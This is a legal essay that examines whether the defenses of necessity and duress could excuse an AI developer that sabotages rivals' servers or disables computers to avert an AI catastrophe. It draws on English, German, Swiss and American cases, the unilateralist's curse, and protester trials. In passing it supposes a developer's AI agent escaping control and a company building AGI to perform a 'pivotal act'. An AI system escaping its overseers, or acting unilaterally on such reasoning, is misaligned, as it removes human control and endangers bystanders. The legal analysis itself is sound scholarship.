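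The leading case on duress as a defense to murder is *R v Howe*, which the House of Lords decided in 1987. Michael Howe and another young man, Bannister, took part in beating a seventeen-year-old, whom a third man then strangled. The next night Howe and Bannister strangled a second victim themselves. They said that an older man named Murray had ordered the attacks and that they feared similar treatment if they disobeyed. According to e-lawresources' *R v Howe & Bannister*, the House of Lords held that duress is no defense to murder, whether the defendant did the killing or only helped. Lord Griffiths wrote that he "would do nothing to undermine" the sanctity of human life, "be it ever so slight."

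Lord Hailsham accepted that the rule could be harsh, but thought that prosecutors, the Parole Board and the royal power of mercy could deal with the most agonizing cases. A developer that killed people to save many more would therefore have to hope for leniency after a conviction, as the shipwrecked sailors did in *Dudley and Stephens*. Duress is available, however, on a charge of conspiracy to murder, so a defendant whom the police stop early may have a defense that he would not have if he had carried out the killing.

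English judges made a narrow exception in *Re A*, a case about conjoined twins whom the court called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on blood pumped by Jodie's heart. Without surgery, Jodie's heart would probably fail within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer, and both girls would die. Separating them would give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life but kill Mary within minutes. Their parents, devout Catholics, refused to consent.

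All three judges thought the operation lawful, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Ward compared it to self-defense, because Mary, through no fault of her own, was draining Jodie's lifeblood. Lord Justice Robert Walker emphasized that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie, not to kill Mary. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. He thought the worry in *Dudley and Stephens* about who should choose the victim did not arise, because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death."

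Brooke discussed the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987. An army corporal testified at the inquest that he and dozens of others had been in the water at the foot of a rope ladder. A young man on the ladder, unable to move from cold or fear, blocked it for at least ten minutes. The corporal had him pushed off, and nobody saw him again. Brooke thought the same considerations would apply to a pilotless aircraft that was running out of fuel and heading for a crowded town. The people on board were "destined to die", so someone could bring the plane down on waste ground to save the people in the town.

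That example could support drastic acts, but Ward tried to limit how far the case applied. He wrote that it was authority only where three things were true: nobody could save X without causing Y's death, Y's continued existence would inevitably kill X within a short time, and X could live independently but Y never could. Later judges have also been cautious. The Human Rights Law Centre's *No defence of necessity in euthanasia cases* reports that in 2013 the Court of Appeal declined to develop a necessity defense for euthanasia. The article *The greater good* criticizes *Re A* for making the preservation of life the guiding principle of necessity, and proposes basing the doctrine on human rights and democracy instead.

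The law could change. The terms of reference for the Law Commission's review of homicide law in England and Wales include the role of duress (Law Commission, 2025). The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) schedules the consultation on defenses for summer 2027 and the final report for 2028.

### The hijacked aircraft in Germany

Germany's highest court has considered a case much like Brooke's aircraft and come to the opposite conclusion. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed without a fight. This incident and the September 11 attacks led the German parliament to pass a law letting the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

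Six frequent flyers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck it down. The court held that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board treats them as "mere objects" of an operation to save others, which violates their right to life and their human dignity. It held this even though they were probably "doomed anyway," because the constitution protects a life equally however little of it is left. The court also called it "an entirely preposterous fiction" that passengers consent to this when they board.

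The judges were also worried about mistakes. Pilots and cabin crew had told them that fighter pilots can see very little inside another plane, that messages from the cabin are unreliable and that the situation can change within seconds. An order to shoot would therefore usually rest on suspicion, and nobody could reliably know that the passengers were doomed. A company forecasting what an untested AI system will do is at least as uncertain as a minister watching a hijacked plane.

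The court held that shooting down an unmanned plane, or one carrying only the attackers, would not violate human dignity, since the attackers had created the danger and could end it by turning back. But the state would still have to consider people on the ground whom the debris might hit.

The court left two questions open. One was whether the criminal law would punish someone who gave or carried out such an order anyway. Most German lawyers hold that section 34 cannot justify killing an innocent person, however many others it would save, though a court might still excuse the killer. The other was whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives when an attack is aimed at destroying society and its legal order. A developer facing human extinction would naturally invoke such a duty. But the court was discussing what the community might demand of its members through the state, and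 it did not suggest that a private company could make the same demand.

### Counting lives in America

The Model Penal Code's commentary, which Lyons quotes in a law journal article, says that taking one innocent life is "ethically preferable" to losing many. The Hawaii commentary says that because every life has equal value, saving more lives than one takes is ethically and legally justified. It adds that, if all the other conditions were met, Hawaii's statute would cover a crew who threw passengers overboard to save an overloaded boat, which is what Holmes went to prison for.

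The drafters also observed that many of their examples would satisfy the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits a person to cause harm as a side effect when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. Some moral philosophers reject adding up lives altogether, but the text of the Code does not.

### Hospitals and electricity

These differences would matter a great deal if a developer disabled many computers. Suppose some of them ran hospital equipment or helped control the power supply, and 2,000 patients died.

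In England the charge would depend on what the developer knew. Juries can treat a death as intended if the defendant knew it was virtually certain. A developer that knew patients would almost certainly die could face a murder charge, to which necessity is normally no defense. *Re A* would not help the developer, because the patients were not killing anyone and many of them could have recovered. If the developer had foreseen only some risk of deaths, the more likely charge would be manslaughter, which the rule in *Howe* does not cover. The developer's response would still have to be reasonable and proportionate.

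The developer might use Brooke's argument about the aircraft and say the patients were going to die in the catastrophe along with everybody else. But doctors could see that Mary was dying, while the developer would be relying on a forecast that many experts reject. And if the argument justified the patients' deaths, it would justify anyone's, so the rule against killing would stop applying whenever someone predicted the end of the world.

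Under the Model Penal Code, the developer could at least ask a court to weigh the 2,000 deaths against the lives it expected to save. By this formula, the act is justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 4 million. American law on killing is therefore the most open to the developer's argument, but also the most exposed to the problem of tiny probabilities. The developer could not choose which law applied. An act that disabled computers around the world could kill patients in Manchester and Frankfurt as well as Honolulu, and prosecutors in each place could bring charges.

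Acts against a single machine raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A developer that shuts down another firm's server to stop its own escaped agent needs to know what else the server is running. If the server belongs to a hospital, shutting it down could kill a patient and turn what looked like a minor trespass into a homicide.

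## Mistaken belief and dangers the actor helped to create

A developer might break into a rival's servers to prevent a catastrophe and later learn that the rival's model was harmless. The Model Penal Code's necessity defense covers honest mistakes, even unreasonable ones, but it gives less protection to people who were careless in judging the danger or in helping to cause it.

### Honest mistakes and careless ones

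Under Section 3.02(2), which the encyclopedia article *Justification* reproduces, a defendant who was reckless or negligent "in appraising the necessity for his conduct" loses the defense, but only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The *Maine Revised Statutes* limit the defense in almost the same way.

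Suppose a developer's engineers misread a test, conclude that a dangerous model is running in a data center and shut the data center down. The shutdown causes hospital equipment to fail, and two patients die. If the misreading was honest but negligent, the developer keeps its defense to a charge of intentionally damaging computers, but not to a charge of negligent homicide. If the engineers knew the test was unreliable and went ahead without checking, a jury could find them reckless and convict them of manslaughter. Under the Code, a careless belief therefore limits the defense mainly when somebody dies, because many property crimes require intent.

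In California, the same negligent mistake would defeat the defense to every charge, including charges of intentional crimes. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction also requires a reasonable belief that the act was necessary, not just that the danger was real. A developer that persuades a jury that AI could kill everyone must therefore still show that it reasonably believed its act was necessary to prevent that.

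Wayne Hsiung, the animal-rights activist, tried to meet this standard with photographs from the farms and written opinions he had collected from a veterinarian and two lawyers. The California Court of Appeal found no emergency, so it did not have to decide whether his belief in the necessity was reasonable, but it held that his mistake about the law mattered to some of the charges. A developer could collect similar evidence, such as test results and opinions from outside scientists. Those scientists should have nothing to gain, since a company that sabotages a competitor may profit from it.

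### When experts disagree

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similar. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives lower figures for a different event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly, the 2030 figure rises to 1 percent. Given the advances of 2026, the rapid case is probably more relevant.

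These numbers are far below Amodei's one in four, but they measure different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the AI Impacts survey and reports the complaint that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

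A prosecutor would say that most experts think a catastrophe is unlikely, and the developer would answer that a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is intolerable. The developer's argument is stronger, because a reasonable person can hold a minority view, especially one that many prominent scientists share, and by late 2026 few jurors would find it strange to think that AI *might* cause a catastrophe.

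The developer would also need to have believed that one company's model was about to cause a disaster and that sabotage was the only way to stop it. The surveys give much less support for these beliefs, because their questions were about AI in general over years or decades. The developer would need its own evidence, and it would have to explain why other companies with similar evidence had not acted.

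### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm," but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate that when several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, the step gets taken too often, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it.

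Their model has N actors, each of whom wants to act only if the act would benefit everyone. In fact it would do harm. Each actor estimates its value with some random error, and p is the chance that the error is large enough to make the harmful act look good. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten actors each have an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. This is true even if none of them is selfish or biased. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

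AI companies hire from the same small group of people and read the same forecasts, so their errors are probably not independent. If all ten companies always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful act would be only 5 percent, but their agreement would be no better evidence than one company's judgment.

The unilateralist's curse gives a court reason to be suspicious of even a sincere and intelligent defendant. Companies that looked at the evidence and decided to do nothing are not on trial, so the defendant is likely to be the company that expected the act to achieve the most.

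Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, though this is hard if the information is dangerous or the plan is secret. Another is for each actor to assume that their estimate of the act's value is the most optimistic in the group, and to correct it accordingly. In one worked example, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate, but each of four actors should go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation of the error above zero.

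The remaining remedy is for each member to keep their own opinion but let the group decide, which the paper describes as "comply in action, defy in thought." The group might follow existing laws, which would rule out most of the acts a developer would need to defend. It might hold a majority vote among those able to act, or each member might try to predict how such a vote would go. The paper points out that these votes would exclude people who are unable to act only because they thought the act was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among companies able to disable the world's chips would leave out everyone who had decided that nobody should build such a powerful system, along with nearly everyone the act would affect.

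Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often control the problem. A researcher can advance a promising malaria drug that may have side effects, because later testing is meant to find them. He thinks the curse is most serious where society has no such safeguards, and names future AI as an example. Secret sabotage fits his description, since nobody outside the company could catch a saboteur's mistake until afterwards.

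The developer can use the same argument to defend sabotage. If any of ten companies can release a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger will release it, and sabotage might correct that kind of error. But the paper treats blocking a project as having the same problem, since one of ten companies able to wreck a project will eventually wreck a safe one.

### What deference can cost

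Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own argument. They answer that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who proved right than those who proved wrong, and that a vote including the public might have supported Ellsberg.

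According to the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, this is not enough. It lists other people who did good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The post argues that society already punishes dissent heavily and that a principle of conformity would only add to the pressure.

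These examples better justify a developer's employee leaking a document or refusing an order than a developer attacking a rival. Tubman helped people who wanted to escape, Petrov chose not to trigger a drastic response, and neither imposed a large risk on millions of bystanders.

Still, the post is right that deference has a downside, which could be enormous if the catastrophe is real. Suppose the act is necessary and each of the ten actors has a 60 percent chance of recognizing this. The table compares three decision rules, again assuming independent judgments.

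| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead (each actor errs 5% of the time) | Chance that a necessary act does not (each actor sees the need 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may go ahead | 40% | 0.01% |
| At least two must agree | 9% | 0.2% |
| At least six must agree | Less than 0.001% | 37% |

Requiring a majority to agree almost eliminates harmful acts, but more than a third of the time the group also fails to do what would have saved everyone. Requiring only two actors to agree prevents most of the harmful acts and adds very few failures to act when action was needed. Real judgments overlap, so the benefit would be smaller than in the table, but the result suggests that a jury considering whether a belief was reasonable could sensibly ask whether anyone independent of the company looked at the evidence and agreed that it had to act.

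The inaction of other companies is weaker evidence against the developer than it looks, because the people running them may have agreed that the act was necessary but held back for fear of prison.

### How the rules on fault differ

A defendant whose belief was correct and reasonable may still have helped to create the danger. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, Robinson (1985) imagines a man whose camper has a defective muffler. A spark from the muffler starts a forest fire that threatens a town, so he burns a field as a firebreak. When prosecutors charge him with burning the field, he pleads necessity.

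Section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code treats him like a person who misjudged the danger. If he was negligent in bringing about the situation, he loses the defense to a crime of negligence but keeps it against a charge of intentional arson. New York's statute, as published on the New York State Senate's website, covers only a situation that arose "through no fault of the actor," so negligence could cost him the defense to both charges. California's instruction requires that he "did not substantially contribute to the emergency" and doesn't mention fault, so on a literal reading he could lose the defense even if the muffler had just passed an inspection.

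Robinson finds two faults in the Code's version. First, it doesn't specify what the man must have been negligent about. He may have been careless about the muffler with no reason to expect a spark, or he may have expected a spark but not a fire that would threaten a town. Second, the Code mentions only recklessness and negligence. Read literally, it lets a man who deliberately started the forest fire keep the whole defense, while a careless man loses part of it.

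DeGirolami's *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (2009) argues that courts should not read the Code so literally. On his reading, a person who deliberately created the danger loses the defense to intentional crimes. He found that nearly every American jurisdiction bars people from pleading necessity when their own criminal wrongdoing created the necessity.

### The arsonist and the firebreak

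Robinson thinks barring the defense is a mistake even for the worst kind of offender, whom he calls the grand schemer. For example, a man who hates his neighbor wants to burn down the neighbor's farm. He sets a forest fire that threatens a town, knowing that the farm is the natural place for a firebreak. He then burns the farm and saves the town.

If the law denies the arsonist a defense for burning the farm, he has less reason to save the town once the forest is alight. The neighbor could also lawfully stop him, even if the neighbor cares more about his crops than about the townspeople's lives. And if a passer-by helps to burn the field, the passer-by would be justified while the arsonist would be a criminal for the same act. Robinson concludes that burning the farm should be justified for everyone, including the arsonist.

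He would punish the arsonist for the earlier act instead. The man set the forest fire intending it to lead to the burning of the farm, so he is guilty of intentionally destroying the farm as well as the forest. If he had only been aware of a risk that somebody would have to burn the farm, he would be guilty of recklessly destroying it. If he could not have foreseen this, he would be liable only for whatever crime he committed in starting the fire. The arsonist's guilt doesn't depend on who lights the firebreak. If nobody lights it and the town burns, he is liable for that too, which gives him a strong reason to help.

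Robinson had a precedent in Colorado law, under which a witness who lies in court to get an innocent person executed is guilty of murder, although the execution itself is lawful.

Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that most criminal law theorists favor this approach, but the law mostly bars the defense. Alexander (2021), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no theoretical problem, because a person can be culpable at the earlier time and blameless at the later one, and each act can be judged separately. He believes the Model Penal Code comes close to doing this.

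DeGirolami disagrees with Robinson. He gives the case of Joe, a drunk man who may have stabbed his girlfriend Jane with a broken bottle. Joe can't find a phone and a neighbor can't help, so he drives Jane to the hospital, where the police arrest him. Joe did the right thing by driving, but DeGirolami thinks that calling an act justified also implies that the actor does not deserve punishment for it, and that this judgment should take account of how the emergency arose.

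He would therefore presume that a person whose intentional or reckless crime directly caused the emergency has no defense. The defendant could rebut the presumption by offering evidence that he committed no such crime, that it did not directly cause the emergency, or that the evil he avoided "clearly and substantially outweighed" the one he chose. Joe might well succeed on the last ground, because a woman's life was at stake.

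### A developer that advanced the technology it fears

Most leading AI companies have warned about the dangers of advanced AI while racing to build it. Under the Code, a prosecutor would use those warnings to show that a developer knew of the risk it was creating. The developer would reply that the risk was worth taking to have a careful company in the lead, and the jury would have to decide whether that made the risk justifiable. If found reckless, the developer would lose the necessity defense to a manslaughter charge but could still raise it against a charge of intentional break-in.

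Robinson's question about the muffler is even harder to answer here. Suppose the developer publishes a training method, a rival copies it but skips its safety tests, and the rival's model starts to escape. The developer may have been careless in publishing the method but had no reason to expect the rest. The Code does not say which of these events the developer must have been careless about.

In California, much depends on how broadly the court defines the emergency. If the emergency is the worldwide race to build AGI, a leading developer has contributed to it as much as anyone, but if it is a model escaping from a rival's data center tonight, a paper the developer published two years ago is a much smaller contribution. The developer also needs the narrow definition because courts require the danger to be imminent.

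That argument doesn't help a developer that enters another firm's servers to stop its own escaped AI agent, because the developer plainly contributed to the emergency. California would seem to deny it the defense, and New York would too if the developer was at fault for the escape. This is an odd result, since the developer may be the only one that knows how to stop the agent, and denying the defense gives it a reason to stay out and let the agent do more damage. Robinson's approach works much better here, because it would justify the entry and punish the developer for letting the agent escape.

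However, Robinson's proposal deters people from creating dangers only if creating them is a crime, and legislatures have mostly not made it one for AI. A company that carelessly released an agent may have been reckless about the risk that the company would later have to break into somebody's servers. But hacking laws generally punish people who enter a computer intentionally, so there may be no crime of recklessly causing a break-in. The company would then have a defense for entering the servers and face no criminal charge for making the entry necessary.

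DeGirolami's presumption would not normally apply to an AI developer, because it covers only people whose *criminal* conduct caused the emergency, and training an AI model is normally lawful. Even if the developer had committed a crime, it could invoke the presumption's exception by arguing that human extinction clearly and substantially outweighs almost anything it did. That exception makes sense for Joe and Jane, but it would cover nearly every defendant who claimed to be preventing human extinction.

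### "Rivals would have built it anyway"

The developer might argue that it didn't cause the danger, because other companies would have built the same technology anyway. One commenter on the forum post about the curse argues similarly that someone else would have invented the machine gun slightly later. The commenter adds that an invention able to end human history is different, because more than its timing is at stake.

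Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If three companies race to build a dangerous system and any one of them would have finished it, none of them caused the danger on this test, because it would have arisen without that company. But when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts usually treat both fires as causes. California's word "substantially" could support treating all three companies as causes too.

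If the developer's work brought the danger forward by a year, it contributed to this emergency even if a similar one would have come later. In that year, a legislature might have acted or researchers might have found a way to make the system safe. The developer would be pleading that it had no lawful alternative left when its own work had helped to reduce the time available for lawful alternatives.

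The claim about rivals is a forecast, and people in a race have made it wrongly before. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He told nobody at first. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

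Even if the forecast was correct, a developer that sabotaged a single company would have difficulty arguing necessity, because rivals would probably do the same work just as easily.

### Building a powerful system in order to act

Suppose a company spends years building AGI to perform a pivotal act of the kind Yudkowsky describes. A prosecutor would compare the company to Robinson's arsonist, since both planned the later act before the emergency existed.

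The comparison is only partly fair. The arsonist created the danger, while the company set out to develop a way to deal with a danger it expected others to cause. The company is more like a man who expects careless campers to start a forest fire and buys a bulldozer to cut a firebreak through somebody's field. He planned to damage the field if he had to, but he didn't cause the fire, and on Robinson's account he would not be guilty of causing the need for the firebreak.

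But a powerful AI system can be both the tool for preventing a catastrophe and a source of the danger. The company's progress may show rivals what is possible and push them to move faster, as Critch warned, and the system might escape its control. If the company knew of these risks when it started, Robinson would treat it as having recklessly helped to cause the later act. If it *wanted* its rivals to become dangerous so that it would have grounds to attack them, it would be a grand schemer. Read literally, the Code would let even that company keep its defense, though on DeGirolami's reading the company would lose the defense to intentional crimes.

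The outcome would therefore depend heavily on what the company's leaders believed years before the emergency. Their early emails and plans could show whether they expected their own work to speed up the rivals they were preparing to stop.

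## Trials of people who broke the law to prevent a catastrophe

No AI developer seems to have pleaded necessity in a criminal trial. The closest precedents involve protesters, who since the late 1970s have told judges that they trespassed or damaged property to prevent nuclear war, climate change and, most recently, human extinction caused by AI. Most of them lost before a jury could consider the argument.

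### Nuclear weapons and El Salvador

*Commonwealth v. Capitolo*, the case in which Judge Spaeth defended necessity as a general justification, began in 1979, when protesters crawled under the fence of the Shippingport nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, sat down and refused to leave. They said the plant endangered the public. The trial judge would not let them argue necessity, and a jury convicted them of trespass. Spaeth's court ordered a new trial, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reinstated the convictions in 1985. It held that defendants must offer evidence that they faced a clear and imminent harm and could reasonably expect their actions to avoid it, although the state's statute does not mention imminence.

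California's courts had already taken a similar position in *People v. Weber* (1984), an appeal by protesters against nuclear weapons. The protesters feared a nuclear war, but no one could predict when or whether it would start. The court rejected their defense. The California Court of Appeal still quotes the rule from *Weber* that a defendant must show "imminence of peril" as well as threatened physical harm and the lack of any legal alternative.

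In another California case, *In re Weller* (1985), people who trespassed at a plant that made nuclear missiles lost because they had not offered enough evidence that they lacked an adequate alternative. Judge Clinton White acknowledged that many unlawful acts, such as the Boston Tea Party and the Underground Railroad, may look necessary in hindsight. He thought people could judge this only from a distance, so those who defy the law must accept the short-term consequences and hope that historians "will look charitably upon them." A developer that expected an AI catastrophe to kill everyone would object that nobody would be left to make that later judgment.

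The most influential federal decision is *United States v. Schoon* (1991). In December 1989 about thirty people entered the tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted that America should keep its tax dollars out of El Salvador, and splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet. The United States was funding El Salvador's government in a civil war, and the protesters said they wanted to prevent killings there. The trial judge barred a necessity defense. Gregory Schoon and two others appealed their convictions for obstructing the office and disobeying a federal officer.

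The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions with a general rule, although it could have relied on the weakness of the protesters' evidence. The court defined *direct* civil disobedience as breaking the law being protested, or stopping officials from carrying it out in a particular case where a specific harm would follow. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters, for example, were breaking the segregation rules they opposed. *Indirect* civil disobedience means breaking some other law to protest. Schoon did not object to the rule against obstructing tax offices, so his protest was indirect, and the court held that necessity is never a defense to indirect civil disobedience.

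The judges reasoned that a lawful government policy could not count as a legal harm merely because someone opposed it. They also thought an indirect protest was unlikely to prevent the harm, since Congress would still have to change its mind. And because Congress can always change its mind, they thought petitioning it was always a reasonable alternative to breaking the law.

### Criticism of the *Schoon* rule

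Judge Fernandez agreed that Schoon should lose but was not sure that necessity rests only on weighing consequences. He thought it might also depend on what conduct is right in the circumstances. In a 1993 law review article on the case, James Cavallaro criticized the court for replacing a case-by-case inquiry with a blanket rule.

The court's argument about alternatives is its weakest, because being able to petition Congress does not mean a petition would work in time. If the same reasoning applied outside protest cases, a court could deny the defense to Feinberg's hiker because he could have written to the cabin's owner. The court's distinction also fits badly with legislative preclusion. Someone who breaks the law he objects to challenges the legislature's decision more directly than someone who blocks a doorway, yet the first fares better under *Schoon*.

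The argument about causation is much better. The fake blood could save someone in El Salvador only if it persuaded a large number of voters or politicians, and a judge can see without a trial how unlikely that was. The rule also prevents defendants from using every trespass trial to debate foreign policy. But a judge could reach the same result by applying the ordinary test, and could still hear the rare protester whose act might prevent the harm.

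State judges sometimes let such protesters argue necessity. In 1987 a judge in Northampton, Massachusetts, did so, and the jury acquitted the activist Abbie Hoffman, President Carter's daughter Amy and others who had protested against CIA recruiting at a university. More recently, anti-war protesters threw paint-soaked play money on the lobby floor of the weapons maker L3Harris in the same city and refused to leave. According to Common Dreams, Judge Ogulewicz let them plead necessity, but only after converting the criminal charges into civil ones with lower penalties.

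### Pipelines and coal trains

On October 11, 2016, climate activists in four American states closed the valves on pipelines carrying oil from Canada. One of them, Ken Ward, cut a chain in Washington State and turned off the flow. He said that climate change was already a catastrophe and that decades of lawful campaigning had failed to stop it.

The trial judge excluded Ward's necessity defense. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and a second convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), a state appeals court reversed the conviction because the judge had violated his constitutional right to present a defense. In Washington, the defense requires that the defendant reasonably believed the crime was necessary "to avoid or minimize a harm," that this harm was greater than the harm he did, that he had not brought it about himself, and that he had no reasonable legal alternative.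 It does not separately require that the harm be imminent. The appeals court thought Ward had offered enough evidence for a jury to consider the defense.

The word "minimize" matters because Ward could not have stopped climate change by closing one pipeline for a few hours. A court that required him to prevent the harm would have rejected his defense. Under Washington's test, a developer that removed one of six dangerous projects could at least argue that it had reduced the danger.

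In 2016, George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, stood on railroad tracks in Spokane, Washington, to block trains carrying coal and oil. The trial judge was willing to let him plead necessity, but prosecutors challenged this before the trial, and two higher courts agreed with them that Taylor had lawful alternatives. In 2021, Washington's Supreme Court sided with Taylor, holding that a defendant can create a question for the jury about lawful alternatives by showing that he tried them and they failed.

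This is nearly the opposite of *Schoon*, since Washington's court asked what had happened when Taylor tried political action. *Ward* and the decision in Taylor's case both allowed a jury to decide whether the protester was justified, without holding that he was.

In Minnesota, three people who took part in the same pipeline protest as Ward also won the right to plead necessity. They never used it, because the judge acquitted them in October 2018 after prosecutors failed to prove that the three had damaged the pipeline. Common Dreams (2018) reported that the defendants regretted losing the chance to present their evidence, and that courts in Montana and North Dakota had refused the defense to other participants.

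### Acquittals that did not last

Two European courts acquitted climate protesters on grounds of necessity, and higher courts reversed both decisions.

In November 2018 twelve activists played tennis inside a Credit Suisse branch in Lausanne, Switzerland, to protest the bank's investments in fossil fuels and mock the tennis champion Roger Federer, who advertised for it. In January 2020 a judge acquitted them of trespassing. He accepted that the danger from climate change was imminent and that nothing milder would have made the bank respond.

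An appeals court reversed the acquittal, and Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court rejected the necessity defense in 2021. It said that a danger is imminent only if it is likely to strike within a short time, such as hours. It also held that the defense protects the interests of particular people, whereas the effects of climate change could strike anyone, anywhere, at any time. On this reasoning, a danger to all of humanity gives a defendant a weaker claim than a danger to one neighbor. That seems morally wrong, but it does prevent everyone from claiming the defense at once. A developer in Switzerland who was worried about extinction would have to identify a particular person whom the AI system was about to harm.

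The German case concerned a small wood near the railway station in Flensburg, where a developer planned to build a hotel and a parking garage. An activist occupied a tree to stop the felling. In November 2022 a local judge relied on section 34 of the Criminal Code to acquit him of trespassing, giving great weight to the constitutional duty to protect the climate. The state's higher court overturned the acquittal in August 2023 and sent the case back. It held that climate protection did not justify the trespass, essentially because opponents of the project had to use the lawful means available in a democracy.

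The Flensburg activist lost his case even though he was physically protecting the trees he wanted to save. This gave him an advantage over most protesters, because his act was direct in the ordinary sense of the word.

### England

In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a chimney at the Kingsnorth coal power station. The activists argued that they had a lawful excuse because they were protecting other property from climate change. Judges have since made such arguments much harder to present to juries.

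In 2024 police arrested five supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil over a planned protest at Manchester Airport. According to The Canary, an outlet sympathetic to the defendants, Judge MacAdam withdrew the defenses of necessity and reasonable excuse for all five. The judge also withdrew self-defense for Ella Ward because there was "no immediate threat." The jury therefore heard no expert evidence about the climate, and it convicted four of the five. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others* (2025), the judge said he had to impose immediate prison sentences to deter them and others.

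Two of the five, Daniel Knorr and Noah Crane, sprayed orange paint on Oxford's Radcliffe Camera in October 2023 to demand an end to new oil and gas licenses. Just Stop Oil (2026) says that before their trial, Judge Gledhill ruled out two other defenses, proportionality and belief that the owner would have consented. He also suggested he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, but that they might go to prison if a jury convicted them. They received suspended sentences in September 2026.

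Judges sometimes rule on the necessity defense during the trial rather than before it. The Canary describes the trial of anti-war activists who said that a Teledyne factory made components for weapons used in Gaza. Judge Smith ruled out necessity and several other defenses after the jury had heard all the evidence. The defendants dismissed three of their four barristers and addressed the jury themselves.

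English jurors can still acquit someone against the judge's view of the law. In March 2023, Trudi Warner held up a placard reminding jurors of this outside a London court where climate protesters were on trial. Judge Silas Reid had barred the protesters from explaining their motives. The government wanted to prosecute Warner for contempt, but Byline Times (2024) reported that Mr Justice Saini refused permission and called her "a human billboard." Jurors could also acquit a company on trial for sabotage out of sympathy, but the company could not count on this, and jurors would probably have less sympathy for it than for a student protester.

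### Wayne Hsiung and the chickens

The fullest recent opinion on planned lawbreaking is from the California Court of Appeal, in the case of Wayne Hsiung, a former corporate lawyer who co-founded the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere. Starting in 2016, he repeatedly entered Sunrise Farms, a Sonoma County egg farm with about 800,000 hens, through unlocked doors and filmed birds that appeared to be sick, injured or unable to move.

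On May 29, 2018, Hsiung returned with several hundred activists. An owner told them to leave. Hsiung referred him to a law professor's written opinion that the group was acting lawfully and walked past him toward a barn. Farm employees struggled to close the door against the activists, who went on to a second barn and took several chickens. The group livestreamed all this on social media. Police arrested Hsiung and many others.

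The following June, activists went to Reichardt Duck Farm in the same county. Some locked themselves by the neck to the processing line. The line then started moving, but workers stopped it before anyone was seriously hurt. Hsiung disapproved of this tactic and did not take part, but he had given the activists legal advice. He came later that day to lead a vigil, and police arrested him again.

Hsiung represented himself at his trial in 2023. The judge refused to let him argue necessity because she thought that the defense covered only harm to humans and that a planned action could not be a response to an emergency. The jury convicted him of conspiracy to trespass, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, and refusing to leave the property. He served about half of a 90-day sentence.

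On April 30, 2026, the California Court of Appeal agreed that Hsiung could not use the necessity defense, but it relied only on the second reason. It left open whether necessity could ever cover harm to animals. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained groups of people, and both protests took place around an animal-rights conference. Hsiung had said these "were not hasty decisions." The judges quoted a dictionary definition of an emergency as something unforeseen and concluded that the activists had not faced one.

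Hsiung's supporters disagree. A lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project told Roemer, for *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (2026), that cruelty does not stop being an emergency "simply because it is ongoing." He has a point, since a hen that cannot reach water is in immediate danger however long the activists have been planning. But activists who time a rescue to coincide with a conference seem to have been able to wait, and that was hard for Hsiung to explain.

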